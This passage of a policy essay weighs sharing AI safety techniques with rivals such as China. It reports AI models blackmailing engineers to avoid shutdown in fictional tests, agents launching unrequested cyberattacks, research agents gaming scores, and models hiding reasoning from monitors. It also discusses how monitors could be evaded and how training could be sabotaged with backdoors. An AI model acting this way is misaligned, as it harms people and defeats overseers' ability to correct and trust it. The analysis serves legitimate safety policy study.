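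The delay could easily do more harm than that, because a loss of control is irreversible too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that humanity may get only one chance to control automated AI research. A year of study adds little risk if the rival's dangerous systems are ten years away, but if they are six months away, the technique would arrive too late to prevent an accident.

Withholding a technique may also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could keep their secrets from a determined superpower. Security that strong might take years to build, and it would drive away foreign researchers the companies depend on (at most American AI companies, they say, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals). If China can steal a technique anyway, refusing to share it only delays China, and the United States gives up whatever it might have asked for in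 return.

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner himself expects American safety work to be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights of an advanced model. A thief would get the model's capabilities and any safety training it had received, but not necessarily the monitoring and containment its owners used. So a country that cannot protect its models has another reason to tell its rivals how to run them safely.

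### Explaining a safeguard can expose it

A laboratory might use a second AI system to check its main model's reasoning for signs of deception. To teach a rival this method, the laboratory would have to explain which signs the monitor looks for, and the rival would then know which ones to avoid if it ever wanted to evade the monitor. Sharing a safety technique can also reveal past failures. If a laboratory describes how it stopped a military model from obeying forged orders, the rival learns that the model used to obey them.

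Such details would be especially useful to a saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues think states should improve their ability to disrupt one another's AI projects, for instance by poisoning the training data or corrupting a model's weights. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame the damage on bad luck. An attacker who knew how the victim tested its models could choose damage that the tests would miss.

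Cryptographers have long dealt with this worry by designing ciphers that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. A safeguard that works only while nobody understands it will not last long, particularly since Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. But many AI safeguards, unlike ciphers, have no small part that can stay secret when the rest is public, so explaining them does help an attacker to some degree.

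Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which AI inspectors would examine a rival's code on the rival's premises and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits. This would reveal much less than a visit by human experts. A country could show that it was following the rules without explaining its safeguards, but the inspections would not help a rival that wanted to learn how to build them.

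### If no technique is good enough

Some people, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025), think that no available technique would control a superintelligent system. On this view, sharing safety techniques would mainly give a rival false confidence.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recounts one of Yudkowsky's examples. Evolution shaped human beings to leave as many surviving children as possible, yet people who know this still choose to have two children or none. An AI system could similarly understand what its makers wanted and not care. Tegmark says current training mostly teaches models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can control individual systems reasonably well today,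 but they expect that a full-speed attempt at automated AI research would probably end in loss of control even with the best existing safeguards.

False confidence in a shared technique is more dangerous than the loss of restraint that a working technique can cause. Take again the government that will accept a 10 per cent risk and holds back because it faces 30. Suppose the shared technique seems to remove three-quarters of the risk but removes only a sixth. The government goes ahead because it believes the risk is now 7.5 per cent, when the true figure is 25. If it had understood the technique, its own limit would have stopped it.

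Whoever shares a technique could reduce this problem by also sharing the evidence of where it fails, though officials under pressure to win might still read only the encouraging part. If the rival was going to build the system anyway, removing a sixth of the risk is better than removing none, so this objection also depends on whether the rival would otherwise have stopped.

People who hold this view think the common interest lies in stopping. *We're all in this together* argues that rivals could cooperate on a ban because almost nobody wants everyone to die, but could not cooperate on building a superintelligence because they want different things from it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the halt and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The Astral Codex Ten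 reader replies that this reasoning would rule out every arms control treaty, yet countries have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Amodei thinks that only truly convincing evidence of danger could persuade two competing superpowers to pause, and he says people who want a pause should work first on producing that evidence. If he is right, even someone who would never share a control technique has a reason to share tests that show such a technique failing.

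### Ordinary reasons for secrecy

Tegmark says that companies that claim to have a control plan but won't show it to their competitors are lying. He reasons that if such a company lost the race, it would be better off with a winner that could control its AI, so it should want its competitors to have the plan. The logic is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out several everyday reasons for secrecy.

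One reason not to share safety techniques is commercial. Customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask, so the method that makes it reliable is part of what a company sells. Secrecy meant to protect a product can also hinder safety work. Amodei mentioned that some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to guard against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their model's outputs. Outside researchers then can't check that reasoning for signs of deception.

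Governments also want to know what they will get in return. AXR Lab (2026), a newsletter, describes "chains of suspicion" in which a country that wants to share finds it hard to do so because the other may not reciprocate, particularly if it believes a small advantage could grow into a permanent lead. The newsletter contrasts AI with CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose founding document rules out military work and requires publication of its results. Governments could pool their physicists there because nobody expected the findings to help win a war.

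Prestige can discourage sharing or encourage it. A government proud of being first may not want to give away the techniques that put it ahead, while one that wants to be seen as generous may share a good deal. AXR Lab notes that China presents its leadership in AI as a matter of openness, and that 29 countries have joined a new Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI. Accepting a technique can also hurt a country's pride, because it means admitting that a rival developed it first.

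Leaders also worry about looking weak at home. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the enemy as worse than risking nuclear war. An American president who gave China a control technique would hear a milder version of this from the opposition. If the technique worked, voters would never see the accident it prevented. But they would hear about the next Chinese advance in AI, and opponents would blame it on the shared technique, whether or not the technique had contributed.

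## The case for sharing some techniques and withholding others

A blank form for reporting AI accidents and a method for training drones to obey orders both count as safety techniques, but sharing the drone method with a rival is much riskier. Supporters of selective sharing would therefore judge each technique separately. Existing rules on research with rivals offer little guidance for this, because few address the risks of a particular technology. Under the rules Bucknall and colleagues describe, academics may have to check their collaborators against sanctions lists and consult lists of export-controlled goods, and companies must report some foreign investments.

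### Four risks and four kinds of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire:

1. The work could advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones.
2. It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular and so shrink the leader's advantage.
3. It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, researchers who estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks need to know where those networks are weak.
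4. It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of safety work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking that another party's claim about its AI systems or computing is true. It reveals little because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does not teach anyone to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

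Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may notice how its owners protect it, and designing checks that run on the chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. A rival that helps design a check could build in a flaw and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such checks in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

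Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company's safety plan should contain. They mostly record what the participants already know, so there is little to leak, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. Companies could even adopt a common standard for protecting model weights, provided each kept its own security measures secret. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give examples of Chinese organisations doing this but consider them exceptions.

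Infrastructure, which includes the computers and software that safety researchers use, is riskier to share because it has many other uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a military model. But sharing a cluster makes it harder for either country to hide what it is doing there. Some software is fairly harmless to share. For example, Inspect, a testing platform from Britain's AI Safety Institute, helps researchers run tests without revealing anything secret about a model.

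Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The methods used to measure an ability can also improve it, although the measurement itself does not. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks so much that some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements avoid most of these problems.

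Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against any of the four. They based this ranking on their expert judgement of what could go wrong in each area and did not study how much rivals had learned from past joint projects. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so cooperation in an area that ranks as easy could still do little for safety.

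### RAND's more cautious advice

In January 2025, RAND proposed a simpler rule, which was to prefer risk management and incident reporting to technical cooperation. The first two topics largely overlap with what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so the two publications agree on them. They differ on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rank among the easier areas for cooperation even though much of it is technical research.

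RAND argues that keeping techniques secret could matter even if it gives a lead of only a few months, especially if AI progress speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them.

Nontechnical talks could also benefit the United States directly. When RAND was writing, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it. An American official could ask which reports had proved useful and which had only created paperwork. RAND also thinks, based on the history of nuclear weapon locks, that experts who have met and know each other's work can more easily cooperate on something more ambitious later.

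An official can apply RAND's line between technical and nontechnical help without understanding how a technique works, but it will sometimes misjudge what is safe to share. A technical method for counting chips might reveal very little, while a frank conversation about how a laboratory handled an accident could reveal a lot about its models. RAND acknowledges that nontechnical help, like a technical safeguard, could encourage China to use AI in more dangerous settings.

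### Sorting five techniques

Suppose a Chinese laboratory asks an American one for five things. The table rates each request on each of the four risks. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

| Item | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report format | Low | Low | Low | Low | Share |
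| Method for checking computing use | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Share after public review |
| Dangerous-capability test | Low | Medium | High | Low | Share results, withhold questions |
| Interpretability tool | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Decide case by case |
| Training recipe | Low | High | Low | Low | Withhold, or trade for something |

The incident-report form has fields for which model was involved, what it did, how its operators noticed and whether they could stop it. Sharing the blank form reveals almost nothing, although a completed one might reveal a good deal.

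The method for checking computing use would let each country confirm that the other had kept to an agreed limit on training. The method reveals little about how to build a model, but it may reveal something about the chips and data centres it runs on. Each country would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the method, so the American laboratory should let outsiders examine it first.

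The dangerous-capability test might include a request to help break into a power company's network. Its questions would reveal which weaknesses American experts worry about, and RAND points out that a developer could use such a test to train the same ability into a model. The laboratory has options between handing over the whole test and refusing. It could describe the general method and publish its own models' scores. It could also test the Chinese model in a secure environment that hides the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of this approach.

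The interpretability tool might show whether a model is asserting something it represents as false. RAND notes that discoveries in interpretability have occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers, who cannot buy the best chips. A tool that only flags signs of deception is less likely to lead to them than one that explains how a model reasons. The tool would also run inside the recipient's laboratory, so the Chinese engineers might be the ones who worry about a backdoor.

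The training recipe carries the greatest risk of helping the rival. If it stops models from hiding their mistakes, for example, it could make Chinese models more reliable and so more useful to companies and armies, though it would not advance the best AI in the world, because the American laboratory already uses it. RAND similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, works just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology as for teaching respect for freedom. Experiments could help show how much capability such recipes usually add.

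### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A country that does not want to give a technique away might still trade it. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology, and in return the others promise not to seek the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on much of this knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines whether a similar bargain could slow an AI race.

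In the model, two states do research over many rounds. Some discoveries turn out to harm both states when one first uses them. The first state to develop transformative AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. At any point, the leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Sharing keeps the two states from duplicating work and the laggard from repeating the leader's mistakes.

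Stafford and Trager find that paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing works. Suppose the laggard is 12 months behind and has no hope of winning once it is 18 months behind. If it stops research, it reaches that point after six months. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, may refuse the deal. A single large payment at the start does not help, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

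Sharing knowledge avoids this problem. If the leader always hands over what it discovered 12 months ago, the gap stays at 12 months, so the laggard can go back to racing whenever the leader breaks its promise. That threat gives the leader a continuing reason to share, and no court or world government has to enforce the deal.

When the rewards for winning are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is moderate. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and so little reason to share, while the laggard won't give up if it is close enough to have a good chance of winning. Nobody knows whether the American lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more, is in the workable range.

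Each side also has to judge whether the other is cheating. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They add that a leader who hides a discovery usually cannot sell products based on it, because the products would reveal it to the laggard. But a government could still use the discovery secretly in its own research or its army.

The NPT is encouraging but imperfect evidence. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option, although the protection of nuclear-armed allies also restrained some states. Critics of the treaty believe civilian help has spread weapons technology.

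China is also a much stronger laggard than most countries that accepted the NPT. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. They think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

The bargain is also harder to make with safety techniques alone. Stafford and Trager's laggard can return to the race because the knowledge it receives keeps it close to the leader. If it received a technique that added nothing to capability, it would fall further behind each month and lose its ability to threaten a return, just as it does when the leader pays in cash. For the bargain to be self-enforcing, the leader might have to share some capability too, which is what supporters of selective sharing most want to withhold.

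A second problem is that a rival may not believe a threat to withhold a safety technique. If the giver gains 3 from a safer rival (*s*) and loses 2 from a smaller lead (*c*), it is better off sharing the technique even if it gets nothing in return. A rival that knows this can refuse to promise anything and wait. If *s* is only 1 and *c* is still 2, the giver would rather keep the technique unless it gets restraint worth more than 1 in return, so its threat is believable. Conditions therefore make sense for the training recipe but not for the incident-report format, which the giver should publish.

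### Combining chip restrictions with cooperation

The best-known version of selective sharing in 2026 comes from Amodei, who would withhold computing chips from China while cooperating with it on safety. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), explains why he thinks the need has become urgent. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and progress has been much faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed when a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

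His answer is "pacing", which means slowing improvements in capability enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping progress altogether. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
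3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

The same essay asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). It also called for action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes, as a single step, that the United States seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is close to what RAND had recommended.

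A country can consistently withhold chips while sharing safety techniques if chips mainly provide capability and the techniques mainly provide safety. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, so a country that wants a lead has an obvious reason to withhold it. Amodei still hopes that other companies will adopt safety methods once a laboratory has published them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* supports a similar "dual-track" strategy, on the grounds that China will develop advanced AI whatever the United States does, even if China stays behind.

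Critics reply that a country cannot contain a rival and also expect its help. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that this contradicts Amodei's appeal for cooperation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look like aggression to another.

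The language Anthropic's CEO uses about China may matter as well as his policies. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, questions whether China will negotiate after he called it a "grave danger". It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

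Engineers who might one day use a shared technique also feel this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and who feels he has no choice but to join the race. A researcher with these views might suspect that a safety method from Anthropic was meant to slow DeepSeek down.

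Hostile countries can still cooperate, however. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War but still worked with it on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

The criticism is much stronger against pacing than against sharing safety techniques. A Chinese laboratory can use a published method even if its government is angry about export controls on chips. Pacing would require China to slow its own progress, perhaps while those controls were already slowing it, and to trust that the United States was slowing down too. A country that expects to end up permanently behind has little reason to agree. If the United States wants both a larger lead and a pacing agreement, it may eventually have to give up some of one to get the other.

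### Are the safest techniques to share the least useful?

Selective sharing may mean sharing only the techniques that don't matter. A technique that makes AI systems much more reliable also makes them more useful, so it is both worth having and risky to share. A blank form for reporting incidents is harmless partly because it does little.

Some invented numbers show the difference. With the figures used earlier, sharing a training recipe that removes 40 per cent of the danger is worth 2 to the giver, while sharing the incident form is worth 0.05 if it removes 1 per cent. If sharing the recipe reduces the giver's advantage by 3 and sharing the form reduces it by 0.01, the giver should share the form and withhold the recipe, but it then gives up almost all of the available protection.

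The form is still worth sharing because its benefits slightly outweigh its drawbacks. But a government that has shared everything on its safe list should not assume it has dealt with the danger. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) similarly describes possible agreements between the United States and China as perhaps superficial but a possible start to something larger.

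Some techniques on the safe list are still important. A method for checking computing use reveals little about how to build AI, but Amodei's global pacing plan could hardly work without something like it. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also calls for verification methods that can work between rivals who do not trust each other. But such a method is useful only if the two governments agree on a limit to check.

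Tests of monitoring systems may be another exception. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could cooperate on evaluating the systems that supervise an AI model without taking the same risks as in evaluating the model itself. These tests bear directly on loss of control, since they check whether a monitor would notice a model trying to evade it. Some risk remains, because a saboteur could learn from the tests where a monitor has gaps.

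Completed incident reports, too, can be much more useful than the blank form. Amodei wants every leading AI company to act as if the attacks by OpenAI's agents had happened to it. To do that, a Chinese company would need to know what the agents were doing beforehand, which safeguards failed and how people eventually stopped them. A report with those details could prevent a similar accident, but it would also reveal more about OpenAI's systems, so the objection is partly right even here.

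The training recipe need not be withheld forever. If a government came to believe that a loss of control would do twice as much damage as it had assumed, the benefit of sharing the recipe in the example would be 4, which is more than the harm of 3. The harm may also shrink with time, as the laboratory that invented the recipe moves on to better methods. An old recipe could still be useful to a rival that is a year behind, because the rival is only now building the kind of system it was made for.

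## Whether safety techniques can be shared without sharing capability

Selective sharing works only if someone can tell how much each safety technique also increases what an AI system can do (its capability spillover). If every useful technique has a large spillover, helping a rival with safety also helps it compete, and most of the reasons for withholding techniques still apply. But if the spillover is often close to zero, the main reason left for secrecy is fear of what the rival would do with AI that obeys it.

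### How a safety method became a product

The usual example of a large spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
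2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety researchers liked the method because judging an answer is easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good. A system can satisfy a badly written rule and still do something nobody wanted. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017, partly to address this problem.

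RLHF was also commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, launched later that year, relied on the same method. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) attributes the overlap between safety and capability to people's preference for intelligent assistants. Someone comparing two computer programs will usually pick the one that runs, so training a model to please that person rewards competence along with good behaviour.

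In 2022, a laboratory could not have shared the safety benefits of RLHF with a rival while withholding the commercial ones, because the same training produced both. It could still have withheld its data, which were expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 2-Chat needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

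The safety benefit of RLHF has since proved narrower than the commercial one. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of its data for teaching good behaviour came from ordinary chats. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, say that this had been enough for models that mostly chatted but not for agents that use software tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. A rival that had adopted RLHF for safety would by then have had a good product but much less protection than it expected.

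### Measuring the overlap

RLHF is only one method. Ren and colleagues tried to measure more generally how strongly safety and capability are correlated. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then reduced each model's standardised scores to a single capability score using the first principal component, the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

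Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

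| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
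| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth mostly measured capability, unlike tests of how it tends to behave. On two of the behavioral tests, the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule, since they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

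The results also suggest that help would matter most for problems like sycophancy, which a rival's own progress won't fix because they get worse as models improve. A technique that only raises ETHICS scores is hardly worth sharing, since a rival that builds bigger models will score better anyway.

But a correlation across models does not show how much a safety technique would spill over into capability. The 26 models differed in size, training data and much else, while a government deciding whether to share a technique wants to know what happens when a laboratory adds it to one model. Across language models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate a real safety property when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Nor does a low correlation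 guarantee a small spillover. A method that made a model less sycophantic might also make it a better scientific adviser, because it would stop agreeing with its user's mistakes.

Later studies mostly support the idea that safe behaviour is separate from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by checking what a model believes and whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9 per cent between computing power and honesty. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases.

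The relationship may also be weaker than the early figures suggested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −45 per cent between capability and misalignment scores in 21 models, but 7 per cent in 19 models added later and −16 per cent in all 40. Similarly capable models from different developers differed in safety. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in misalignment rankings and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

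This is encouraging for people who want to share. If equally capable laboratories produce models that differ in safety, the laboratories with safer models must be doing something that others could copy without first catching up in capability. But they may simply put more effort into safety, in which case they have less to share.

Researchers also measure safety less consistently than capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety property often did not. The safety tests may still be good, since a property such as honesty can have several parts. But if a laboratory used a shared technique and its model did better on one honesty test, it could not assume the model would do better on another.

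Measuring spillover directly would mean comparing the same model before and after training with the technique. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they used AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. After each attempt, an evaluator tested the model's mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and rejected the method if the model had become significantly worse at any of them.

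That check protects a developer from losing capability. A government worried about strengthening a rival needs the reverse check, which rejects a method if it makes the model significantly *better*. This check would also need to cover more than three skills, since an army or a chip designer may care about different ones.

A safety technique can make a model more useful without raising its capability score, so a test for capability gains would miss this benefit. Suppose a model can complete 80 per cent of office tasks but sometimes takes unauthorised actions. Its owner therefore gives it only 25 of every 100 tasks, and it completes 20. If a technique stops the unauthorised actions, the success rate stays at 80 per cent, but the owner now trusts the model with 75 tasks and it completes 60, three times as many as before. This gain comes from the added safety itself, so no choice of technique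 can avoid it.

### What a rival would gain from each kind of technique

Some of the most promising recent methods train a model on reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it took these actions 22 per cent of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets, measuring the size of each in tokens (words or pieces of words).

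| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | about 29 million | 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of refusals while using a fraction of the text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

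A rival would probably gain little raw capability from this training, because it teaches conduct and doesn't make a model better at writing code. The rival would gain agents it could trust with more work, and a fairly general way to give a model a character, which need not be one Anthropic would choose. According to zozbot234, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, Anthropic has used a similar method to give various "toy" values to open models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A government that wanted a model loyal to its ruling party could adapt Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which is free for anyone to use for any purpose.

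Interpretability could have a larger technical spillover. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

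An engineer who can see why a model lies can probably also see why it fails at arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists better ways to train and run models among the field's possible uses. These uses are more hoped for than demonstrated, and RAND's warning about more efficient designs rests on occasional cases. A government that watches its citizens could have a more immediate use for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, because the tool's descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred them from the conversation. It is too late to keep this tool secret, since its inventors have released the training code and versions for popular open models.

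Monitoring has perhaps the smallest technical spillover, because a monitor runs outside the model and doesn't make it more capable. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating by their research agents and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A rival would still benefit from learning the technique, because a company that can catch cheating can run more agents with fewer human supervisors.

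A monitoring method may not stay useful for long. Many monitors depend on the reasoning that a model writes down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read activations directly. A rival that received only a method for reading written reasoning might have to replace it within one or two model generations, and the replacement would bring some of the capability spillover that comes with interpretability.

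Tests may be more useful to a recipient than they appear. For each of ten failures, Chen and colleagues gave their agents the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but not the test questions. The agents found methods that improved the scores on all ten. On the deception benchmarks, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at about 4 dollars an hour each, so each failure cost at most about 960 dollars, excluding chips.

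Where a good test exists, sharing it could be almost as useful as sharing the fix. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started 30 new agent runs, each from one of those ideas. These runs did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. A Chinese laboratory with comparable agents might therefore gain little from an American researcher's idea if it already had the tests.

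A rival might gain more from the published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial survey of earlier research on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap, down from 29.4 per cent. They ran each condition only once, so the difference could be partly luck. Still, it suggests that open publication has already given rivals much of what a private transfer would contain.

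This strengthens the case for sharing tests for bad tendencies, such as deception, before tests for dangerous abilities, because a rival's agents could use either kind of test as a target.

A laboratory might also share a model while withholding some of its knowledge. Anthropic has studied a way of confining dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, to separate modules that a developer can switch off. The recipient would get the safety training without, say, the knowledge of pathogens. But the recipient would still get the model's general ability to reason and write code, so this would do more to limit misuse than to preserve the laboratory's lead.

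### Whether a technique works on someone else's models

A technique with no spillover is still useless to a rival if it works only on the giver's systems. Each of Chen and colleagues' methods was a training program, so they could rerun it on another model. They did this with models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvement carried over for all ten failures. In four cases, the larger model also came from a different developer. For example, a method that reduced power-seeking in a small version of Meta's Llama did the same in a larger version of Microsoft's Phi.

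None of those four cases involved a move between an American model and a Chinese one. But the agents found methods for three of the failures directly on Qwen models. In longer runs, they also reduced all ten failures together in Qwen2.5-72B and in GLM-4-32B, another Chinese model. Chinese models clearly respond to this kind of training, but it is less certain that a recipe developed on an American model would work on them unchanged.

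The recipient would not necessarily need the giver's data. Chen and colleagues did not let their agents copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used examples that the target model had written itself. To share such a method, the giver supplies a short program, and the recipient generates the examples with its own model.

The advice data for Claude would be harder to reproduce. Claude wrote the conversations, then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that last step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. They therefore needed a fairly well-behaved model to improve another, and a laboratory without such a model might get much less out of the same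 instructions.

The giver could share the finished conversations, since 3 million tokens is a small amount of text. But Kutasov and colleagues caution that models from other laboratories may react differently, and that details they never thought to document may matter. An engineer who had worked on the original would be useful, so the problem of tacit knowledge remains.

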